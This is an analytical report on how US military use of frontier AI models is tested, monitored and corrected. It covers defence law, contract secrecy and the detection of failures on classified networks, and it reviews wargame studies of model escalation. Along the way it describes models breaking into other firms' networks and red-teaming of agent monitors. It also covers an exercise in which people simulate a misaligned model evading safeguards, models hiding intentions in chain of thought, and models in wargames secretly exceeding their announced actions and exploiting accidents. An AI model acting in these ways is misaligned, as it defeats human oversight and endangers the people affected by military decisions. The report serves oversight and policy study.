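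Judges see evidence only when somebody sues. The finding that Anthropic can't directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude is on the public record because the two fell out. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike on the Iranian school, he said he did not know. Journalists can visit a bombed school or study pictures of it, but they can't inspect log files on a classified network. They learned from officials who were willing to talk that the strike relied on outdated target data.

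### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress sets most of its rules for military AI in the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal year 2026 act, which became law in December 2025. Sections 1533, 1535 and 6603 are the most relevant to testing.

Section 1533 orders the Pentagon to set up a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, documentation, testing and security. The department must then use the framework to assess every "major" AI system. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the full text in the ETO AGORA database of AI laws, defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year that affects an important information system. It excludes systems the department uses only for research or testing.

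Maven would surely qualify. An offensive cyber program like ECHOTRIBBLE might not, because a few dozen operators could run thousands of agents. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an agent can do. Basumallik and colleagues likewise warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads the team, and that officer's organisation also made the 2025 agreements with the AI companies. All the members the section lists come from inside the department. They may well write good tests, but they are assessing systems that their own department buys. The section does let the department rely on other agencies' assessments, which could include CAISI's.

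Section 1535 creates a steering committee of senior officials to plan for AI systems more advanced than today's. The committee's tasks include proposing guardrails and considering how people could override such systems. It has no staff or budget, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will hand the work to subordinates. Outsiders will benefit mainly from the committee's report, which is due on 31 January 2027. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the deputy secretary of defense must make the unclassified part public.

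*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, reproduced by ETO AGORA, requires the intelligence agencies' AI policies to extend "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models in classified environments. The agencies' chief AI officer must set standards for testing in proportion to risk, and for secure computers on which the agencies can test a model before buying it. A companion section, 6602, requires each agency to track the safety and trustworthiness of its AI, according to Lawfare.

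This provision comes closest to what critics of secrecy want, but it has large gaps. Its examples of common uses are machine translation and object detection and recognition, which are much narrower tasks than planning a cyber operation. It sets no deadline. It also applies only to the intelligence agencies, so it doesn't cover a combatant command that uses Maven to choose targets.

For the Pentagon's own duties the act does set dates, though most of the results go only to Congress.

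| Deadline | What is due | Who has to hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Steering committee exists (Section 1535) | Nobody |
| 1 June 2026 | Assessment team exists (1533) | Congress's defence committees, in a briefing within 30 days |
| 31 January 2027 | Steering committee's report (1535) | Congress, and the public for the unclassified part |
| 1 June 2027 | Assessment framework is ready (1533) | The defence committees, in a briefing |
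| 1 January 2028 | Assessments of major systems are complete (1533) | The defence committees, in a briefing |

It is unclear whether the department met the deadlines that have passed. By 30 June 2026, three months after the steering committee was due, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed. They add that this isn't necessarily a cause for concern, because the act doesn't require an announcement. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. The public can't easily tell whether one of the new oversight bodies exists or what it has found, which supports claim 4 fairly directly.

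The timetable is also slow for this field. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to change their buying procedures so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. The assessment framework is due about eight months after that deadline. The act also lets the department choose its own standards and sets no minimum performance for any model. Basumallik and colleagues think this is partly reasonable, since a number written into law would soon be out of date.

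The next act may go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft in June 2026 that would make the test office responsible for showing that autonomous weapons and military AI work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. These duties are sensible, but because of the cuts, fewer people would be available to carry them out.

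A text from the House Armed Services Committee lists an AI incident reporting programme too, along with a framework for deploying models rapidly. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would have the director of national intelligence review how the agencies use AI to support targeting.

None of this was law by the autumn. The House passed its version of the defence act 216–212 in July, but a 50–46 vote in the Senate was not enough to bring the Senate's version to the floor, according to the watchdog group POGO. In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to add protections to the bill.

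### Do civilian AI laws reach the military?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose more about safety. These laws mostly do not cover national security work, though they limit their coverage in different ways.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. It has no general exemption for models sold to the military. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from the "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect national security. They have little to report about a model on a classified network if they can't see how it behaves there.

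New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Legislators revised it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, so it probably leaves much the same gap as that law. Neither state could order the Pentagon to open its systems anyway, because states can't regulate the federal government's operations.

The EU AI Act has the plainest exclusion, since it does not apply to AI systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. However, its duties for general-purpose models apply to a model that a company sells in Europe, even if an army uses the same model elsewhere. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet those duties, lists loss of control among the risks to assess and often calls for independent outside evaluators. An armed force that runs the commercial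 model gets some benefit from those tests, but the Pentagon gets no direct benefit when it runs a version made only for it.

### What the contract records show

The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents on the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government blacked out many of the pages. OpenAI's is the only contract in the set that covers a deployment on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting in September for the other companies' equivalent contracts.

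In OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026, the government blacked out all the text under the heading "System Oversight". Biddle reports that all the text is also missing under a heading on the testing, evaluation and refinement of OpenAI's "mission models". Outsiders can therefore see that the contract deals with testing and oversight, but not what it requires. The Google and xAI documents contain no oversight section, but this proves little because their contracts for classified networks have not been released.

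Outsiders also cannot be sure that they have the right documents. The Pentagon's lawyer withdrew the claim that the "minimal refusal rates" document was the signed contract, then promised the correct version without giving a date.

The companies have released some information. OpenAI published a description of its agreement in February and says its contract bars using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept in March 2026 that he was "not confident in the language at all". Carson isn't neutral, because he co-founded a political group that takes money from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. But OpenAI could address his doubts by publishing the contract, if the Pentagon allowed it.

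Outsiders can have trouble even finding military AI deals. For AI, the Pentagon favours "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules and so don't appear in the government's public spending database, as the journalist Jack Poulson explains. The Trump administration has also begun to phase out anonymous access to a second contracting database, which had been the main public source on more than $100 billion of military AI contracts.

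According to the released documents, all four companies agreed to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" for the Pentagon, in which they predict the dangers of coming AI models, including their own. The reason given in the contracts is the companies' "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". In return, the department may give the companies briefings on its missions and test data from its own uses of AI.

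Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products. She says the forecasts so far offer little evidence, and she thinks they favour dangers that flatter the industry, such as an arms race or "existential" risk. She would prefer independent assessors. She also doubts that companies whose models had just broken into other firms' networks are fit to design the guardrails.

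Khlaaf is right about the conflict of interest, but the clause is sensible. Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, so a department would be careless not to ask them. Developers have also disclosed embarrassing facts, including the break-ins she mentions. But the visible parts of the contracts include no independent check on what developers say. Her objection also applies to the argument that this kind of deployment is dangerous, since much of the public evidence for claim 1 comes from the developers' own tests and risk reports.

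### Models trained on classified data

So far, the public versions have been a rough stand-in for the military ones, but that may change. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The report's opening, quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, warns that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models. According to The Decoder, company staff would need clearances, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and trials would begin with unclassified material. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the resulting models would be separate ones for military use.

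All these accounts come from a single report about plans. In September, Vincent covered early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, but public sources don't show whether anyone had tuned them on secret data.

Training a model on classified data could put secrets in its weights. When an analyst gives today's model a classified report, the model uses it to write an answer without changing its weights. The secret is in the report and the answer, so an outsider can test another copy of the same model without seeing either. Training does change the weights, and a model can later repeat parts of its training data. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training text word for word.

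The government would have to treat the weights of a model trained on secret reports as secret. It couldn't lend a copy to a university or a private laboratory. Test transcripts might contain secrets, so evaluators couldn't publish them without a security review. Outsiders would also learn less from testing the commercial version, because the extra training could have changed the model's behaviour in ways that only someone with the military version could measure.

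Testers with security clearances could also have difficulties. Intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, and a person with access to one often can't see others. If a model were trained on material from five compartments, a tester might need permission for all five before probing it freely. Few people have that permission, and most of them work for the agencies that use the model.

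### Testing behind the fence

Classified testing also has advantages. For example, to measure how often a model ranks the wrong sites as targets, a cleared team could give it the files on 500 sites from a past campaign and compare its ranking with what soldiers later found there. An outside team would have to invent the files. A frontier model might recognise invented files as a test and behave better than usual, whereas real files would contain fewer clues that it was being tested.

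Publishing a weakness can also help an enemy. If an evaluator announced that a certain phrase in a document makes a model overlook missile launchers, a hostile army could start putting that phrase in its radio traffic the same week. Developers of public models face this problem too, and usually fix a flaw before anyone describes it in detail, but an armed force at war may not have time to do that.

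Rival governments are also outsiders, and the secrecy meant to keep them out makes it harder for a state to reassure them. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this with verifying the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had the same first stage, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. A model emits no such signal, and an inspector with its full weights still could not tell whether it would escalate a conflict.

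These are good reasons to test on the classified side, but not to leave the tests to the people who run the system. Someone with a clearance can still be an outsider in the sense used here, as the test office's staff were meant to be. Claim 4 therefore needs narrowing. Secrecy rules out most scrutiny of the deployed systems by academics, the press and the public. Independent scrutiny is still possible if enough cleared people have the authority and skills to do it, but the test office lost half its posts in 2025.

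CNAS has the most detailed public plan for expanding this kind of testing. It wants the government to be able to test models in close copies of real national security systems, without relying only on what developers report. The plan would add alignment to CAISI's areas of work. It also recommends that agencies buy from at least two independent developers and use their purchasing power to support private evaluators, because each group of testers will miss some faults that another catches.

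The most useful of its proposals is an exercise that assumes the model is misaligned. Human testers get the same access the model would have, such as an email account or a code repository, and try to do harm without triggering the safeguards. If they succeed, a misaligned model with similar skills might too. The exercise avoids the problem of evaluation awareness because it tests the safeguards and doesn't depend on the model misbehaving while people watch. An agency could run it on a classified network today with cleared staff. But it doesn't measure how likely the model is to be misaligned, and it will miss any attack the testers don't think of.

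Another proposal would let developers use cryptography to prove facts about how a model was trained. This could help with faults that are hard to find in a finished model. CNAS concedes that the facts that matter for trust are harder to prove while keeping a company's methods private. It also advises agencies not to punish a developer whose model reveals bad intentions in its chain of thought, because the developer might then train the model to hide them.

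The CNAS plan is weaker on who would do the testing. CNAS suggests giving experts security clearances in advance and keeping them on standby for a crisis through the government's existing contracts with AI developers. That would be quick, since most people with the right skills work in the industry. But an OpenAI engineer would not be an outsider when assessing an OpenAI model, and would also have a conflict of interest when assessing a competitor's. Some of the experts would therefore have to come from universities, private evaluators or the government's own staff.

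CNAS doesn't ask the government to publish its testers' findings. The Pentagon could report each year how many systems it tested, how many failed and how many of those it fielded anyway. Congress and the public could then see whether the testing was taking place, and the figures would give an enemy almost no help in attacking a particular model.

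## Whether failures would be noticed and corrected

Some faults get past every test and appear only in use. Claim 5 is that these faults may go unnoticed or uncorrected on a classified network.

Correction can be slow even for ordinary software. When the Scud hit Dhahran in 1991, a fix for the Patriot's clock error already existed. According to a 1992 report by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, Israel had told the US Army on 11 February that its own Patriots lost accuracy after running continuously for eight hours. The American batteries had no comparable data, because commanders feared that attaching a recorder might shut the system down. Army officials assumed that no other crews ran a battery for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant.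 The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

In that case the engineers could read every line of the program, and an ally had already measured the fault, but engineers working with a frontier model on a secret network have neither advantage.

### Following one fault to its correction

Suppose a model on a secret network summarises intelligence reports for a headquarters. When a file holds more than about 60 reports, the model leaves out a few from the middle without warning. One day it omits a report that refugees have started using a bridge on the target list.

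The fault can be traced only if someone has stored the request, the reports, the summary and the model's version number. Developers of commercial software often get such records through telemetry, the data on use and behaviour that a deployed system sends back to its maintainers. An air gap blocks telemetry, so the developer gets no records unless the government or a contractor collects them and passes them on. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not intervene. A risk score probably wouldn't have helped in the bridge case, because a request for a summary looks harmless.

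Next, someone has to recognise that the summary is wrong. This is difficult when the fault is an omission, since the summary reads well and the officer has not read all the reports. A refusal, like those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is much easier to spot. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted several occasions when Claude's restrictions had blocked tasks for government users. There is no comparable public record of its wrong answers. A department that relies on complaints will therefore hear a lot about refusals and little about omissions, and may press its suppliers to fix refusals, which are less dangerous.

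Need-to-know rules, which limit each person to the secrets their job requires, make failures even harder to recognize. The analyst who wrote the report about the bridge would spot the gap at once, but may not have permission to see the summary or the target list.

Complete records don't guarantee that anyone will recognise a failure. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by Claude missed one from January 2026, which the company found only in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its wider search then flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which it had Claude review. A person reading one transcript a minute would have needed about 77 working years. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's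 monitoring of its own agents within three weeks.

An officer who notices that the model left out a report may not tell anyone, because it is quicker to run the request again or read the file by hand. Anthropic told the California court that, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, it had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance. Those customers may well have been satisfied, but every model makes mistakes, so some of Claude's either went unnoticed or were never reported to the company.

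The report then has to reach people who can diagnose the model. Most of them work for the developer, but the officer deals with an integrator such as Palantir. Anyone diagnosing the model also needs a security clearance and permission to see the files involved. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, but its role in the deployment was limited to supplying the model and responding to the department's feedback and requests.

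The headquarters could tell the developer about a simple error without revealing what the reports said. It would only need to say that summaries of more than 60 reports leave some out. The developer has a copy of the same model and could reproduce the fault with more than 60 newspaper articles. This would work less well for misalignment that appears only when the model handles real war plans, or for a trigger phrase that an enemy has planted in a secret file.

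Developers now also have a reason not to ask how their models are performing in military use. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon's Emil Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. The court record in California does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, the law or something else, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Another supplier might still decide that it is safer not to ask such questions.

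Finally, the Pentagon has to approve and install a corrected model. Anthropic can't patch a Claude model like conventional software, so it has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then test before anyone may use it. Anthropic can act faster on its own systems. It disclosed the first break-ins on 30 July 2026 and by 31 August had published a list of changes it had already made.

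The headquarters could sometimes correct a fault without waiting for a new model. Its integrator could stop the omissions by splitting long files into batches of 30 reports, which might take an afternoon. Hegseth's January strategy calls for the department to field new models within 30 days of their public release. That would shorten the wait for a correction, but each new model would bring faults that nobody on the network had seen.

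A failure gets fixed only if it leaves a trace and someone recognizes, reports, diagnoses and corrects it. If each of these five steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, a single failure leads to a fix about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). If recognition succeeds only 20 percent of the time, this drops to 8 percent. At that rate, if the fault occurs 20 times independently, the chance that at least one occurrence leads to a fix is about 82 percent. But occurrences are often not independent. If the network keeps no records, or no engineer has the right clearance, the process will fail at the same step all 20 times.

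### The dispute over a "kill switch"

A central question in Anthropic's lawsuits became how much a developer can see and do on a classified network. In March 2026 Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of "drift", in which Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. In April the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit asked whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

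Anthropic responded on 22 April that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company cannot see how it is used, has no technical means of controlling it and has no "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic*). It called the government's claim to the contrary false (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*).

The government changed its claim about how Anthropic might interfere with Claude. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. The department later told the California court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that it feared a "poisoned" update. In August the court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model.

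The appeals court in Washington still sided with the Pentagon. Its majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not perform certain national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

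Anthropic's lack of access is a good defence against a charge of sabotage, but it also makes accidents harder to prevent, because the people who know the model best can't see it fail or stop it. The Pentagon and its contractors can still switch it off if they notice that something is wrong.

The government's fear of updates also makes correction harder, because the model itself can only be fixed by releasing a new version. A department that suspects its supplier of poisoning updates will want to test each one at length, and will keep using the faulty model in the meantime. The majority held that the law depends on what Anthropic does, not on its motives. A supplier might therefore hesitate to send a correction that also made its model decline some lawful requests.

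### What other suppliers can see

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an arrangement that would let the company see more of how its models are used. It says the models run only in cloud data centres, not on devices in the field, and that OpenAI runs its own "safety stack", the software that surrounds the model and checks its use. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests or answers, and OpenAI can update them. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government on site, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop".

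If this works as described, it is a clear improvement on Anthropic's position. A cleared researcher could look at the faulty summary on the secret side of the air gap, recognise the pattern and work out a remedy without taking a secret document out of the building.

However, OpenAI doesn't give the number of cleared staff in the statement, or explain whether they can read users' prompts or discuss a fault with colleagues who lack clearances. It presents its checks mainly as a way to enforce its bans on certain uses. A classifier built for that purpose would probably not detect a missing report about a bridge. OpenAI published the statement the day after it reached the agreement, so the statement describes OpenAI's plans rather than its experience.

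In March OpenAI added that the department planned a working group of frontier developers, cloud providers and the department's own policy and operational staff. Suppliers could use such a group to warn each other of faults, but OpenAI describes it only as a forum on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security.

Neither Google nor xAI appears to have published a comparable account. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that can run Gemini with no connection to the company. If the Pentagon uses that product, Google would receive no telemetry by default, though it could still have cleared staff on site. There is no public information on who monitors xAI's Grok or how.

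### How much a clean record proves

Lieutenant General Eubank said that none of Army Cyber Command's agents had strayed. The value of that clean record as evidence depends on how often people used the agents and how many failures they would have noticed.

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, each independent of the others. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*). The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance is only 5 percent. Setting e^(−*pn*) = 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which is 0.03 percent after 10,000 failure-free uses.

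That calculation assumes that people notice and record every failure. If they record only a share *d* of failures, the observed rate is *dp*, and the bound on the true rate rises to 3/(*dn*). If *d* is 10 percent, the same 10,000 uses give a bound of 0.3 percent, which raises the maximum number of failures in a million uses from 300 to 3,000.

If an officer spots a bad summary and asks again without recording the failure, it does not count towards *d*, the share of failures that users record. This share also varies with the kind of failure. Suppose users record 90 percent of refusals, 10 percent of omissions and 1 percent of cases in which a misaligned model hides what it has done. After 10,000 uses with no recorded failures, the upper bounds on the failure rates would be about 0.03 percent for refusals, 0.3 percent for omissions and 3 percent for hidden misbehaviour. A clean record is therefore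 the weakest evidence against hidden misbehaviour, the kind of failure that worries Anthropic's researchers most. If *d* is as low as 3 in 10,000, the bound reaches 100 percent, so a clean record cannot rule out any failure rate.

The count also must restart with each new model. 10,000 summaries written in peacetime are weak evidence about the failure rate in the first week of a war, when the inputs are different.

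An armed force could estimate *d* by having two teams check the same outputs separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, 10 of which the first team also found. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, so it probably catches about two-thirds of all errors. That puts the total at around 30, of which the two teams have found 25. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimated total will be too low if both teams overlook the same kind of error, but the method is still far better than assuming that *d* is 100 percent.

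### Whether secret organisations learn from accidents

Sociologists and political scientists have debated since the 1980s how well organisations can control dangerous technology. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents now and then, because small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices can make things worse by making the system more complicated. Perrow's description fits a team of AI agents that share a log and act within seconds well, but it doesn't fit an analyst asking a chatbot for a summary.

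A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, was more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which did hazardous work every day with few serious accidents. They attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let junior people stop the work. These organisations also rewarded people who admitted mistakes. In one well-known case, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The carrier sent its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the next day his superiors commended him at a ceremony.

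Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and reached a conclusion closer to Perrow's. In one of his cases, on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin had been wired wrongly, and it sent the crews of nuclear-armed interceptors to their planes for take-off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

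Sagan gave several reasons why organisations learn less from such events than they should. The cause is often ambiguous, leaders look for someone to blame, people lower down hide their mistakes, and secrecy prevents units from hearing about each other's. The overlooked note about the school at Minab may be a case of one unit not hearing from another. The cause is even harder to establish when a frontier model is involved.

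The nuclear forces learned from some of their mistakes. In November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays at NORAD, the North American air defence command, which then built a separate site for testing. In June 1980 the displays again showed missiles that did not exist. Technicians kept the equipment in the same configuration, and when the fault recurred three days later they traced it to a failed 46-cent chip. But a false warning of nuclear war is hard to miss, and a chip is much easier to diagnose than an AI model.

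The US Navy's submarine force is a stronger example for the optimists, because it learned a great deal despite being very secretive. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, killing 129 people, the Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme to inspect and document every part that keeps water out of the hull. The Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat in the five decades up to then. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Secrecy alone therefore does not prevent learning, but a faulty summary from an AI model is much easier to overlook than a lost submarine. The Navy could also inspect its own boats and order the shipyards to change them, whereas the engineers who could explain a faulty summary work for a company that may never see it.

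### Logging the model as well as its users

The best reply to claim 5 is that the government already watches its classified networks closely. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American policy has long called for monitoring user activity on all of them. The monitoring software can record keystrokes and capture screens. An agency could log a model even more thoroughly, keeping every prompt, document, command and line of its chain of thought. Many commercial customers insist that the developer keep no record of their use, so a model's activity could be better recorded on a classified network than in commercial use. Pistillo and colleagues also want the monitoring to report and block a model's harmful actions.

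This reply is largely right about the first step, that a failure leaves a trace. But the later steps can still fail, as they did with Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted secret documents online in 2022 and 2023. Members of his unit had noticed suspicious behaviour several times. The Air Force's inspector general found that some of them deliberately withheld part of what they knew because they feared that security officials would overreact.

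Security staff also read user logs, but they are looking for people taking secrets out, and an incomplete summary would not make them suspicious. Someone who understands models would have to look for model faults. Anthropic's search shows that there can be far too much for people to read without help, so the agency would need a second model on the secret network, preferably from a different developer, to do most of the reading.

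Claim 5 is therefore well supported for developers, who may see little or nothing of how their models behave on a classified network. It is weaker for the government, which can choose to collect the records itself but would still lack a safe way to tell the developer what it found.

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The agency removes the names and shares the lessons with the whole industry. A cleared office could do the same for military AI, removing the secret content from each report before passing it to the developer. The repository of AI failures and near misses in the Senate committee's draft defence bill could be the start of such a system, but if only cleared officials can read it, the developer still won't learn of failures such as its model leaving out reports.

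## Escalation in simulated crises

Claim 6 is that military use of frontier models can end in catastrophe. This could happen fastest if a crisis escalates into a war between great powers, perhaps a nuclear one.

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a standoff over an island, with their warships close together. A commander asks a model for options, and the model ranks sinking a ship first. A cautious commander can reject this aggressive advice, but a false assessment is harder to reject. If the model mistakes a routine enemy submarine patrol for the start of an attack, even a cautious commander may decide to strike first. Two models can also escalate a crisis by reacting to each other. One side's model recommends a higher alert level, the other side's model interprets the alert as preparation for an attack and recommends the same, and each step looks like a reasonable response to the last.

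Nearly all the experiments so far test the advice that language models give, and armed forces want such advice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project in which language models draft operational plans and play out possible courses of action in automated wargames. The contractors include Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril, and the first users are the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

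### The first games, and a cheap way to calm them

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues established the design for these experiments in 2024. In each of their simulations, one model played eight invented countries over 14 days. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a language model then described the consequences. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, ten times from each of three starting points: calm, an invasion and a cyberattack.

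*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models escalated in simulated crises, with no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones and that nuclear attacks were rare. All five models are now obsolete. The most aggressive, GPT-4-Base, was the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers.

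Elbaum and Panter reran the calm scenario with Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training. They changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and added a request of fewer than 50 words to the instructions, asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting. A staff officer could make either change without technical skill.

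The researchers scored each country's actions from −2 for a peaceful step, such as opening negotiations, to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score was 6.37 with the original settings. A temperature close to zero lowered it to 3.33, and the added request lowered it to 2.76, 57 percent below the original. The request also eliminated nuclear actions, although some escalation remained in every version.

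Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result suggests that careless instructions caused part of the escalation in the early games, but they tested one small model and did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their goals. If one added request can make a model less likely to escalate, another can probably make it more likely to, and a military staff at war might well tell it to seize the initiative.

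Drinkall examined whom models attack in 90 simulated conflicts across three regions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all chose some civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. Drinkall also scored the models' choices for expected civilian casualties, and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test of only a model's opening moves would therefore miss some of its worst choices. However, the menu of actions included civilian targets, and no lawyer reviewed the models' choices.

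### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) contains the most detailed games with more recent models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match. The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each step a score of up to 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions. After both had chosen, the program moved "territory" towards the side that had escalated further, and a side won outright once its lead reached five points.

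The program also created accidents by giving each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was accidental.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that can destroy a country. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action. Eight options ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when losing.

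GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models, and its median peak on the escalation ladder was 175, the level of nuclear posturing. When the scenario set a final turn, it won six of eight games and its median peak was 900, above the threat of a strategic attack. Time pressure may therefore distort a model's advice as well as the judgment of the officer who reads it. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

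The rules probably explain part of the aggression. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, so a concession was usually a losing move. In one storyline, the player was told that the opportunity might not come again. The victory conditions did not include civilian deaths.

### When rival models misread each other

Payne's games are also the best evidence on how rival models interact. When little was at stake, Claude's actions usually matched its announcements. At higher levels of escalation, 60 to 70 percent of its actions went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control and did not recognize that it might be a deliberate tactic.

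The models also relied too much on an opponent's past behavior. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude interpreted this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won. In two other games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended to threaten more than it carried out. Gemini also mentioned that GPT-5.2 might strike this time, but still predicted restraint and lost.

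Threats seldom led the opponent to back down. Only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions were followed by de-escalation from the opponent. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games and made it easier for the models to misread each other. After having an accident, a model sometimes chose to exploit the impression it had made, for example by planning its next escalation so that the accident and the escalation would look like parts of one strategy.

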